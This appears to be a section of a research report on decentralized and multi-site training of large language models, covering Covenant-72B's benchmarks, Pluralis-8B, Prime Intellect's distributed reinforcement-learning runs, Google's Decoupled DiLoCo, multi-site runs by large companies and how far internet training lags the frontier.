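Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters, using the same software to test every model. The two were K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the open research project LLM360 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion. The models answered without seeing any examples, which is why INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here than in its own report.

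| Benchmark | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
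| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven benchmarks and LLaMA-2-70B on two. This is a respectable result, because it used slightly less training compute than K2 and little more than half as much as LLaMA-2-70B. It is also by far the best of the three models in the table that were trained over the internet.

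The comparison is little help in judging how much training over the internet reduces a model's quality, because the models differ in training data, tokenizers and much else. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and K2 from 2024, and Covenant-72B had the advantage of DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text released in 2024. Better data could easily hide a loss of quality from infrequent synchronization and heavy compression.

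The MMLU score shows how much the data matters. Before the final stage of pre-training, Covenant-72B scored 62.5%, below both of its rivals. That stage added 4.6 points using 14.2 billion tokens, about 1% of the total, which included instructions, mathematics and code. Lidin and colleagues attribute the gaps on the other benchmarks mainly to data and training recipes. They mention small experiments in which SparseLoCo did better than ordinary training on MMLU and the two ARC tests with the same data, but they made no such comparison at 72 billion parameters.

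Covenant AI fine-tuned the chat version separately, after the internet run had ended. This version followed instructions better than the K2 and LLaMA-2 chat models. It also scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (26.3%, against 19.1% for K2 and 10.7% for LLaMA-2), but well below K2 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems (63.9% against 79.0%).

None of these models was near the frontier by the time Covenant-72B appeared. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a widely read AI newsletter, that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

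### Training on consumer graphics cards

Owners of ordinary graphics cards could not join the Covenant-72B run because their cards have too little memory for a full replica of the model. Volunteers had long trained smaller models on such hardware. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a 2021 run in which volunteers finished in 22 days a job that would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100s, an older Nvidia data-center chip.

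Pluralis Research has tried to bring these cards into larger runs by splitting the model's layers among participants. Its first public attempt, Node0, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in 2025. Machines with the same layers had to exchange gradients before every step, and waiting for these exchanges became the main bottleneck.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe the successor, Pluralis-8B, whose training ran for 40 days from 14 May 2026. They divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages and, as in SWARM, sent each piece of text by its own route through one machine per stage. Every 20 steps, the machines in each stage averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. Pluralis's earlier subspace method compressed the traffic between stages 100-fold.

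To join, a machine needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, a 200 Mbit/s download speed and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Over the run, 330 contributed machines took part, with a limit of about 60 at once. Demand exceeded that limit, and only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join got in.

New machines no longer forced the others to pause. Each one downloaded a slightly outdated copy of its stage and spent 500 steps catching up before its changes counted. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without lasting harm to the training. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps, whereas INTELLECT-1's developers had gone back to a checkpoint after a similar disruption.

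Pluralis-8B is the best evidence so far that a model of this size can train on consumer cards, but it is weaker evidence that one can train on home computers. Of the contributed machines, 55% had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090), and the rest had workstation or data-center cards. By late June the most common card was the L40S, a data-center card. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, many times what a home computer normally has, so many of the gaming cards were probably in rented servers.

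Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. It ran all the machines in the first and last stages and four in each of the other five, 44 in total. The first and last stages alone had 30% of the network's theoretical speed. If Pluralis used the same type of card in the middle stages, its share was about 56%. Only its machines computed the averages, and a central server decided who could join. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the run was not decentralized.

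Each volunteer held only one of the model's seven stages, but Pluralis had machines in all seven and could assemble the complete model at any time. The design's claimed benefit, that no contributor ever holds the whole model, therefore applied only to the volunteers.

Together, the machines had the theoretical speed of only about 40 H100s, or five of INTELLECT-1's servers. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens per unit of that speed as a standard 8-billion-parameter model does on an H100 cluster. An H100 cluster with the same theoretical speed would therefore have finished in about 25 days instead of 40.

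Delay seems to have limited the contributors more than bandwidth did. Machines with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, while bandwidth beyond the required 200 Mbit/s made no difference. Slower cards were more common among the machines with long delays, so delay explains only part of the gap.

To assess quality, Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B's training loss with that of a reference run in a single cluster, which did slightly better. The reference run used the same compression between layers and the same sparse averaging, and it stopped after 27,000 steps, while Pluralis-8B continued to 60,000. The test shows that unreliable machines and slow links did little additional harm, but not whether 100-fold compression lowers quality, the point on which other researchers disagree with Pluralis.

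### Larger runs since March 2026

Developers have announced larger models since Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos presented Orion-100B as bringing distributed pre-training to 100 billion parameters. Its parameter count alone does not make it the largest run by compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. For example, training a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, an eighth of Covenant-72B's total.

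BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), an April article from a blockchain company, reports that the Bittensor subnetwork that trained Covenant-72B intended to train a model with a trillion parameters after a governance crisis among its operators. At DiLoCo's 20 bytes per parameter, each full replica would take up 20 terabytes of memory and need more than 100 B200s. The network would have to recruit peers that each had more than ten times as many chips as Covenant-72B required of a peer, reduce the memory needed per parameter, or split the model between peers as Pluralis does.

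## Is reinforcement learning easier to spread out than pre-training?

In pre-training, every site has to contribute to the same parameter updates, so slow links between sites do a lot of harm. Reinforcement learning (RL), which developers use after pre-training to improve a model's reasoning, spends much of its computing on generating many attempted solutions to problems. Distant sites can do this without exchanging anything with each other, and only the parameter updates need a well-connected cluster.

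Prime Intellect tried distributed reinforcement learning in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The method worked, but the model barely improved, and the company trained the model's successor in a single cluster.

### Learning from scored attempts

This kind of RL uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests. A training step has four parts:

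1. The model writes several attempts at each problem. An attempt, also called a reasoning trace, includes the working as well as the answer and can be tens of thousands of tokens long.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the same problem. In the simplest version, the advantage of attempt i is A_i = r_i − mean(r), where r_i is its score.
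4. The training program changes the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are right. The average score is 0.25, so right attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

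### Why distant sites can do the writing

A site that generates attempts needs a copy of the model but sends back only text. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes batches of 4,096 attempts with a limit of about 32,000 tokens each. At four bytes per token, the text of a whole batch takes up at most half a gigabyte. With DiLoCo, every site would have to send a pseudo-gradient, which for a model of this size would take up 128 gigabytes uncompressed.

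Generation also needs less memory. A site can store the model in two bytes per parameter, or 62 gigabytes for INTELLECT-2. Training the same model with DiLoCo would take 20 bytes per parameter, or 640 gigabytes, the memory of eight H100s.

Sites still have to download the updated model after every step. If they waited for it, as they do in synchronous RL, their chips would be idle for much of the time. In asynchronous RL, they keep generating attempts with the version they have while the cluster trains and the new version downloads, so the cluster trains on attempts from a model that is a few steps out of date.

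Delay does less harm in asynchronous RL than in DiLoCo, where outdated pseudo-gradients slow down learning. The RL cluster calculates every update from the current parameters, and only the text it trains on is old. A correct solution is still correct if a slightly older version of the model wrote it.

Jaghouar and colleagues tested this by repeating an earlier RL run, DeepScaleR, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training on attempts up to four steps old raised scores as much as training on fresh ones. The test was small, with attempts limited to about 2,000 tokens. INTELLECT-2's training program then treated old attempts as if the current model had written them.

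Longer delays require more care, because the program may be reinforcing text that the current model would hardly ever write. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction Prime Intellect used for its next model. For each token, the program divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the version that wrote it, then multiplies the advantage by this ratio. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the token counts 1.5 times as much. If it has fallen from 0.2 to 0.05, the ratio is 0.25 and the program ignores the token, because it accepts only ratios between 0.5 and 5. The choice of algorithm also matters, since in early tests with attempts up to eight steps old, training collapsed under one algorithm, GSPO, but not under the one Prime Intellect was using at the time.

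### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already been through extensive RL. Over two weeks in 2025, Prime Intellect trained the model on a cluster it controlled, while outside contributors generated attempts at 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. Anyone with suitable hardware could contribute. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing nodes, and in December 2025 it still considered this the largest decentralized RL run.

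After each step, the cluster sent the new model to relay servers, which passed it on to contributors in pieces. This took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbit/s. In the main run, the cluster had enough checked attempts for its next batch about 29 minutes after a download finished. Each training step took 21 minutes, and the cluster rarely had to wait because it trained on attempts from about two steps earlier.

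These figures suit contributors in data centers better than those at home. At 100 Mbit/s, the download would take 83 minutes, so the model would be nearly four steps out of date before the contributor had generated any output. Jaghouar and colleagues say that contributors could use consumer graphics cards, but a 62-gigabyte model needs at least three cards with 24 gigabytes each.

Contributors supplied about 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster, or 82% of the total. One reason was that a filter discarded every problem on which all 16 attempts got the same score, so contributors had to keep generating attempts until they had enough useful ones.

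The filter may not explain the whole ratio. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so for the filter alone to explain the ratio, contributors would have had to generate at least 13 tokens for every one the cluster used. The ratio may instead reflect chip time. A chip has to read the model from memory again for each new token, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Epoch AI notes that generation therefore takes more chip-hours than the operation count suggests.

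### Checking the attempts

A contributor could save money by running a smaller model or by not doing the work properly. To prevent this, each contributor's software recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. Prime Intellect's validators then ran the correct model over a random sample of the submitted text and compared fingerprints. Checking text is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the validator already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once.

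Other checks covered ways of cheating that the fingerprint alone would miss:

| Way to cheat | Check |
|---|---|
| Write with a small model, then run the correct one over the text to get the right fingerprint | The correct model must not find many of the tokens very unlikely |
| Stop early to save time | The attempt must reach the length limit, or the model must have given at least a 10% probability to ending there |
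| Choose easy problems | A formula assigns problems from the contributor's address, the step and the number of earlier submissions |

Contributors who failed a check were penalized and removed. These checks offer stronger protection than Gauntlet gave the Covenant-72B run, because Gauntlet could test whether a submission seemed to help but not whether the peer had done the assigned computation.

The scores were a weaker point. Contributors' own machines ran the tests that decided whether a program was correct, and the only check Jaghouar and colleagues describe is whether the reported scores fell within permitted bounds. That check alone would not catch someone who reported a failed attempt as a success.

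The run also depended on Prime Intellect throughout. The company controlled the training cluster, the relay servers, the validators and the software that assigned the work. It considered letting contributors pass the model to each other, but decided against it because that would have exposed their internet addresses to possible attackers.

### Did the training improve the model?

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* launch announcement had raised the possibility that decentralized training could now reach state-of-the-art performance. Jaghouar and colleagues measured much smaller gains:

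| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

Scores on the training problems rose much more clearly, so the model was learning something. Another aim was to teach the model to keep its reasoning to a requested length. The program subtracted 0.0003 from the score for every token above or below that length, so a right answer that was 2,000 tokens too long would score 0.4 instead of 1. The penalties shrank during training, but the runs ended before the model could reliably keep to the requested length.

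Even the small gains are disputed. Kryś and colleagues reported in July 2025 that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B in independent benchmarking. They cite *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which retested many reasoning models under uniform conditions. Its main results cover models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the INTELLECT-2 finding probably comes from the accompanying online leaderboard.

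The study does show why a 2.2-point gain on AIME 2024 means little. The test has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated tests with different random seeds, scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points, and changing the hardware could shift them by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

Kryś and colleagues also found that most RL runs on small models that already reasoned well brought no significant improvement, though these runs were not decentralized. They therefore leave open whether INTELLECT-2's weak result came from decentralization or from problems with RL in general. Prime Intellect attributed the result to QwQ-32B having already had so much RL that further gains were hard to get, and said that a better base model or better training problems would probably be needed.

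That explanation is plausible. DeepScaleR was one of the few small-model runs whose gains held up in the retests, where it raised AIME 2024 scores from 28.7 to 37.0. Prime Intellect had repeated this run with delayed attempts, so the delay itself seems unlikely to be the cause. But the cause remains uncertain because nobody trained INTELLECT-2 a second time in one cluster.

### INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster

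Prime Intellect's next large reasoning model was much stronger, but the company trained it in a single cluster rather than over the internet. Senghaas and colleagues used 512 H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory, joined by 400 Gbit/s links. This was more than four times as many chips as INTELLECT-1 had at its peak. The work took two months, including test runs and fine-tuning on worked examples before RL began.

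| | INTELLECT-2 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | QwQ-32B | GLM-4.5-Air-Base |
| Parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion, 12 billion active per token |
| Who generated attempts | Outside contributors | 352 H200s in the cluster |
| Who trained | Prime Intellect's cluster | 128 H200s in the same cluster |
| Age of attempts | About two steps | Up to eight steps |
| Length limit | About 32,000 tokens | About 65,000 tokens |

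INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.3 on a newer version of LiveCodeBench. GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai made from the same base model, scored 84.6 and 61.5. RL cannot account for all of the difference, because INTELLECT-3's earlier fine-tuning used many reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Scores were still rising when the run ended.

Senghaas and colleagues give no reason for using a single cluster. The training method did not strictly require one, since it still kept generation separate from training and could train on older attempts than INTELLECT-2 had used. Each generating server worked independently, and doubling the number of servers doubled the output.

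However, the model's size would have excluded many contributors, including people at home. Data centers in different cities could probably still have generated the attempts. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 212 gigabytes, more than two H100s can hold. Downloading it at INTELLECT-2's average speed would take 48 minutes, or about two of INTELLECT-3's 25-minute steps, well within the limit of eight steps. At 100 Mbit/s, the download would take almost five hours, and the model would be 11 steps old when it arrived.

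A single cluster also makes it easier to keep the chips that generate attempts busy. INTELLECT-3's servers switched to each new version of the model in the middle of an attempt. Without this, training steps took more than twice as long.

The training problems had also become harder to hand out to strangers. Some required the model to repair real software over as many as 200 rounds of commands and responses, inside a sandbox (an isolated environment where code can do no damage). INTELLECT-2's contributors had run only short programs, and Jaghouar and colleagues warned that more complex tasks would need stronger isolation. Prime Intellect now runs the sandboxes as a separate cloud service. Distant sites could in principle use it over the internet, but every command would take longer.

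### If more frontier compute goes to reinforcement learning

A developer could spread more of a frontier model's training compute across small clusters if a larger share of it went to RL. The table shows how much could be spread out, assuming generation always takes 4.5 times as much compute as the updates, as it did in INTELLECT-2.

| RL's share of total compute | Generating attempts | RL updates | Pre-training |
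|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| 90% | 74% | 16% | 10% |

Even in the last row, pre-training and RL updates make up about a quarter of the compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 50 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to grow as the problems get harder. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100, there is an 85% chance that all 16 attempts fail and the filter discards them. The contributors then generate, on average, nearly seven groups of attempts for every one the cluster can use. Jaghouar and colleagues also suggest spreading out the updates by training several copies of the model separately and merging them with a method like DiLoCo, but they had not tried this with RL.

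Decentralized RL still needs a strong base model. In the retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR's 37.0 on AIME 2024 was the best result for any model with 1.5 billion parameters, but a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 52.3 without any RL. Both of Prime Intellect's reasoning models began with a model that a large Chinese company trained and released openly. If such companies stopped releasing their best models, decentralized RL projects would have to start from older ones or from models pre-trained over the internet. The best model pre-trained over the internet, Covenant-72B, is roughly level with open models from 2023 and 2024.

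## What does multi-site training by large companies show?

Large AI companies also spread training runs over several sites. Each site is a data center with thousands of chips, one company directs the run, and the links between sites are far faster than home connections. Under these conditions, distance is a minor obstacle. The same may not be true for thousands of small sites with many owners, because the companies' methods rely on having few sites and trusting all of them.

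### Why large developers use more than one site

The main reason large companies train across multiple sites is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) cites projections that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can supply. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said some places could readily support one gigawatt but five would take some work. A request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Utilities also tend to prefer several smaller customers to one huge one, since they could be left with expensive unused equipment if an AI company went bankrupt.

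Hardware failures are another reason to divide a training run into parts that don't wait for each other. In ordinary data parallelism, the chips wait for each other at every step, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds. When the run is divided, each failure stops only one part.

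Large companies also own chips that are idle at certain hours, or too old or too far away to join their main cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents Google's newest training method partly as a way to use these chips.

### GPT-4.5, Gemini and Nemotron-4 340B

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because it had no single cluster large enough. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian: "We had to go to multicluster training." The remark does not specify how many clusters OpenAI used or how far apart they were.

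More is known about Google. Lockwood writes in *multicluster training* that Google trained the first Gemini model across several sites, using groups of 4,096 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Each group held one copy of the model, and the groups trained in sync. For Gemini 2.5, Google again used data parallelism across several buildings. Epoch AI guesses that there were two to four, all close together. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, forecast that four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, roughly 15 to 50 miles apart, would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. A signal crosses 50 miles of optical fiber in about 0.4 milliseconds, so such campuses can work together almost like one site.

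Nvidia tested a longer distance. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in one data center near Chicago, and then on the same number split equally between that site and one in Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The split run was over 96% as fast as the single-site run.

The two sites synchronized their gradients at every step, without DiLoCo. To limit the traffic between them, Nvidia's software averaged the gradients in three stages:

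1. Within each data center, the chips add up their gradients. Each chip ends up with the total for one slice of the parameters.
2. Each chip exchanges its slice with a partner in the other data center.
3. The chips in each data center share the finished slices with each other.

Only one set of gradients crosses the long link in each direction, however many replicas a site has. The software sends it in pieces while the chips continue computing. This procedure gives the same average as a single data center would, so it shouldn't reduce the model's quality.

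Nvidia's multi-site training does need a fast link. Nvidia does not give the link's speed, but sending 340 billion 16-bit numbers once would take 3.6 minutes at 25 Gbit/s and 5.4 seconds at 1,000 Gbit/s. A company can lease or build such a link between two data centers, but not to every small site.

### Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run

Epoch AI worked out what ordinary data parallelism would require on a much larger scale. Its design places data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The data centers would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips in total and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run when Epoch AI wrote.

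The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The design works if the sites can exchange gradients in a small fraction of the time they spend computing:

- **Computing.** With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run has about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete one every 4.8 seconds.
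- **Sending.** The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each. Links of 6 million Gbit/s would carry it in about 0.19 seconds.
- **Distance.** A signal takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 0.024 seconds for the whole network.

Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds and lengthen the run by at most 5%, or five days. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would still cost only $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the servers.

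The batch size is the least certain part of this calculation, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from published research. If the best batch were ten times smaller, the sites would have only 0.48 seconds per update, and the same exchange could lengthen the run by 45%. Faster links could reduce that increase to about 5%, the minimum set by the travel time. The supply of text is a larger problem. The run would use nearly seven times the existing supply, estimated earlier at 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI chose pre-training as the hardest case, but expects that much of the compute in such a cluster would in practice go to reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data, which are both easier to spread out.

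Epoch AI nevertheless thinks companies will enlarge single sites first. Long links can fail, a divided run is harder to manage, and each location needs its own permits. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need too much communication for a dispersed network. At the time, the developer Crusoe was building a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming with room to grow to 10 GW, although Microsoft was planning to link large data centers in different regions. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer several sites only for clusters above 10 GW, with each site drawing from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts.

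Even the smallest site in the 23-site design would draw about 300 megawatts and contain 110,000 chips. Although the sites are geographically dispersed, each would have been among the largest data centers in existence a few years ago.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

With DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, a slow or broken site still delays all the others. In April 2026 Google published Decoupled DiLoCo, which solves this problem.

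Google calls each replica, together with its chips, a learner. A central synchronizer keeps the shared version of the model and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the learners exchange the model in fragments. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. The procedure is:

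1. **Independent learners.** Each learner trains on its own data without waiting for the others. After every step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update to each fragment.
2. **Minimum quorum.** When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until at least K learners have reported. In most of Google's tests K was 1, so a single working learner was enough to keep the run going.
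3. **Grace window.** If there is time to spare, the synchronizer waits a little longer so that more learners can contribute.
4. **Token weighting.** The synchronizer combines the learners' changes, giving more weight to those based on more text.
5. **Outer step.** It applies DiLoCo's outer optimizer to the result and sends the new fragment to all learners. They replace their own version with it and continue training.

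The grace window costs no computing time because learners keep training while a fragment is in transit. The spare time is

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize),

where τ is the number of training steps that may pass during the exchange, in this case two. If a step takes 1 second, the quorum 0.3 seconds and the synchronization 0.9 seconds, the slack is 0.8 seconds. The synchronizer may use part of this and keeps the rest as a safety margin.

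A learner's weight is

w = tokens × (tokens / steps).

Suppose learner A takes 24 steps with a million tokens each. Learner B is slower and takes only 12 steps of the same size. Learner C has lost half its chips and takes 24 steps with half a million tokens each. Their weights are in the ratio 4:2:1. B and C have processed the same amount of text, but C counts half as much as B because it used smaller batches, which give noisier gradients.

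Google also changed the synchronizer to average the lengths and directions of the learners' changes separately. The combined change is then about as long as a typical learner's, whereas a plain average shrinks as learners are added. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, using this method for everything except the word-embedding layer raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

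After a short interruption, a learner continues with slightly outdated parameters and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long interruption, it copies the model from a healthy learner. The others keep training during the copy, which INTELLECT-1's servers could not do.

### What Google trained and what it simulated

Google's results combine real training runs that used on the order of a thousand chips with simulations of up to 2.4 million chips.

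| Question | Result for Decoupled DiLoCo | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does quality suffer? | About the same as data parallelism, up to 9 billion parameters | Real training |
| How much computing do failures waste? | 88% useful work with 1.2 million chips, compared with 58% | Simulated |
| How fast must the links be? | 0.84 Gbit/s for eight data centers, compared with 198 | Simulated |
| Can different chips work together? | Yes, with no time lost to waiting | Real chips, with some artificial delays |
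| Does it work across the United States? | As fast as in one data center, with 12 billion parameters | Real training |

In the quality tests, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for the same size of model trained with data parallelism. On image benchmarks it averaged 55.3, compared with 56.2, and the 2- and 5-billion-parameter models were also slightly behind. The largest of these comparisons by compute used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is half of INTELLECT-1's total, so Google has not published evidence that the method works at frontier scale.

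For the failure simulation, Google assumed that each chip fails once a year, a rate it chose arbitrarily. It then calculated the share of the cluster's time that went into useful training steps:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, whole run stops | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism, can continue without failed chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
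| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Douillard compares Decoupled DiLoCo's 88% with the 27% for a run that stops completely when chips fail. The fairer comparison is with the 58% for a run that continues without the failed chips, because large developers already have software that can do this.

Eight learners with a total of 1.2 million chips do as well as one data-parallel run with 150,000 chips. Each learner also has 150,000 chips, so the advantage comes from dividing the cluster into smaller groups. This helps enormous runs most. At the same failure rate, a run with 1,000 chips would have a failure only about every nine hours, so it would gain little.

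Google also trained the 5-billion-parameter model while simulating the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster. It removed and restored learners and shrank batches to match the simulation. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, only slightly below the 70.1 of a model trained with data parallelism and no failures.

In the mixed-hardware test, four learners used TPU v5p chips and four used either v5e or v6e chips (Google's paper gives both). The slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest, and Google added further random delays of 10%. When the synchronizer waited for all eight learners, 84% of the time was useful, and the 2-billion-parameter model scored 54.4 on text. With a quorum of one and no grace window, no time was lost, but the score fell to 51.4 because most updates included only one learner. Adding the grace window raised the score to 55.3, still without lost time.

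Google also measured the benefit of borrowing idle chips, starting with four learners and imitating a daily cycle in which more became available. When 12 extra learners helped with half of the computing, the run took 62% as long as it did with four learners alone. Data parallelism took 80% as long under the same conditions, partly because it had to stop and copy the model whenever learners joined.

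The most direct evidence is the cross-country run, in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions, connected by links of 2–5 Gbit/s. Douillard describes that bandwidth as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centers. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data center. Data parallelism over the same links was 10 to 20 times slower or worse, though no company would attempt it without reserving more bandwidth. Google published the speed of this run but no benchmark scores for the model.

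### Sites on different continents

Much greater distances would add little delay, for example if a company trained a model with 30 billion parameters at two sites 15,000 kilometers apart, connected by a 25 Gbit/s link.

At that distance, a signal would take about 75 milliseconds to arrive, which would be a serious delay for chips that exchange data many times per step but not for sites that synchronize every few minutes. Bandwidth would be the tighter limit, because sending all 30 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take about 19 seconds, roughly 250 times the signal delay.

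A developer could therefore combine sites on different continents if each has a good connection. The same exchange would take an hour and 20 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, so a nearby home with that connection would be harder to include than a distant data center with a faster one.

### How much carries over to many small sites

Decoupled DiLoCo's handling of interruptions should carry over best to volunteers' machines, because the run never waits for one particular machine. Volunteers' machines drop out far more often than data-center chips fail, and they differ more in speed.

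The links between sites are a greater difficulty. In the 12-billion-parameter run, each fragment had about 500 million parameters, or 8 gigabits at 16 bits each. Sending one takes 4 seconds at 2 Gbit/s and 80 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. Since a site must send a fragment at every step, the slower line would require steps of at least 80 seconds. Compressing to 4 bits would shorten this to 20 seconds, and Google found that it did almost no harm, but with 2 bits the training loss rose by 32%. SparseLoCo used 2 bits without such an increase, so combining the two methods might work better, but Google did not test this.

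Memory remains a limit too. The synchronizer stores the outer optimizer's data, so a learner needs only about 12 bytes per parameter instead of DiLoCo's 20. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would still need 8 terabytes at every site, which is the memory of about 100 H100s.

There is also little evidence about large numbers of learners. Google tested no more than 16, and its 2-billion-parameter model scored lower with 16 learners than with four, averaging 54.5 versus 55.9 on text and 33.6 versus 36.8 on images. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce this gap, but the penalty for adding learners is likely to matter much more with hundreds or thousands of them.

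Decoupled DiLoCo also assumes all the learners are honest. Each one reports its own token count, and the synchronizer uses that count to set the learner's influence. This is reasonable inside Google, but in an open network a participant could report false counts to gain more influence, so the organizers would need something like Covenant AI's Gauntlet to check the work.

Nvidia's test and the 10 GW design carry over least to training across many small clusters, because both depend on very fast links between a few large sites. Epoch AI says that spreading a run over more than 1,000 sites would require different methods, and that very small data centers would offer little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them." It also considers training over the ordinary internet unlikely to produce a frontier model. A company that can get power and permits for large sites has little reason to use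 thousands of small ones, so the people who do so would more likely be those who cannot build large data centers or who want to avoid detection.

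## How far is dispersed training from the frontier, and who could gather the chips?

Dispersed training is far behind the frontier. The largest training run over the internet with published results, Covenant-72B, used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known run by a company. Epoch AI reviewed the field in December 2025 and thought better methods could take internet training to frontier scale, but it doubted that anyone would gather enough chips this decade.

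### The gap at the end of 2026

Epoch AI compared internet training with the frontier by total compute and by speed. Internet training runs had used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, roughly 1,000 times as much. Epoch AI estimated that the largest active internet network, which was training Covenant-72B, performed 9 × 10^17 operations per second. The largest data centers could train at about 3 × 10^20 operations per second, roughly 300 times faster.

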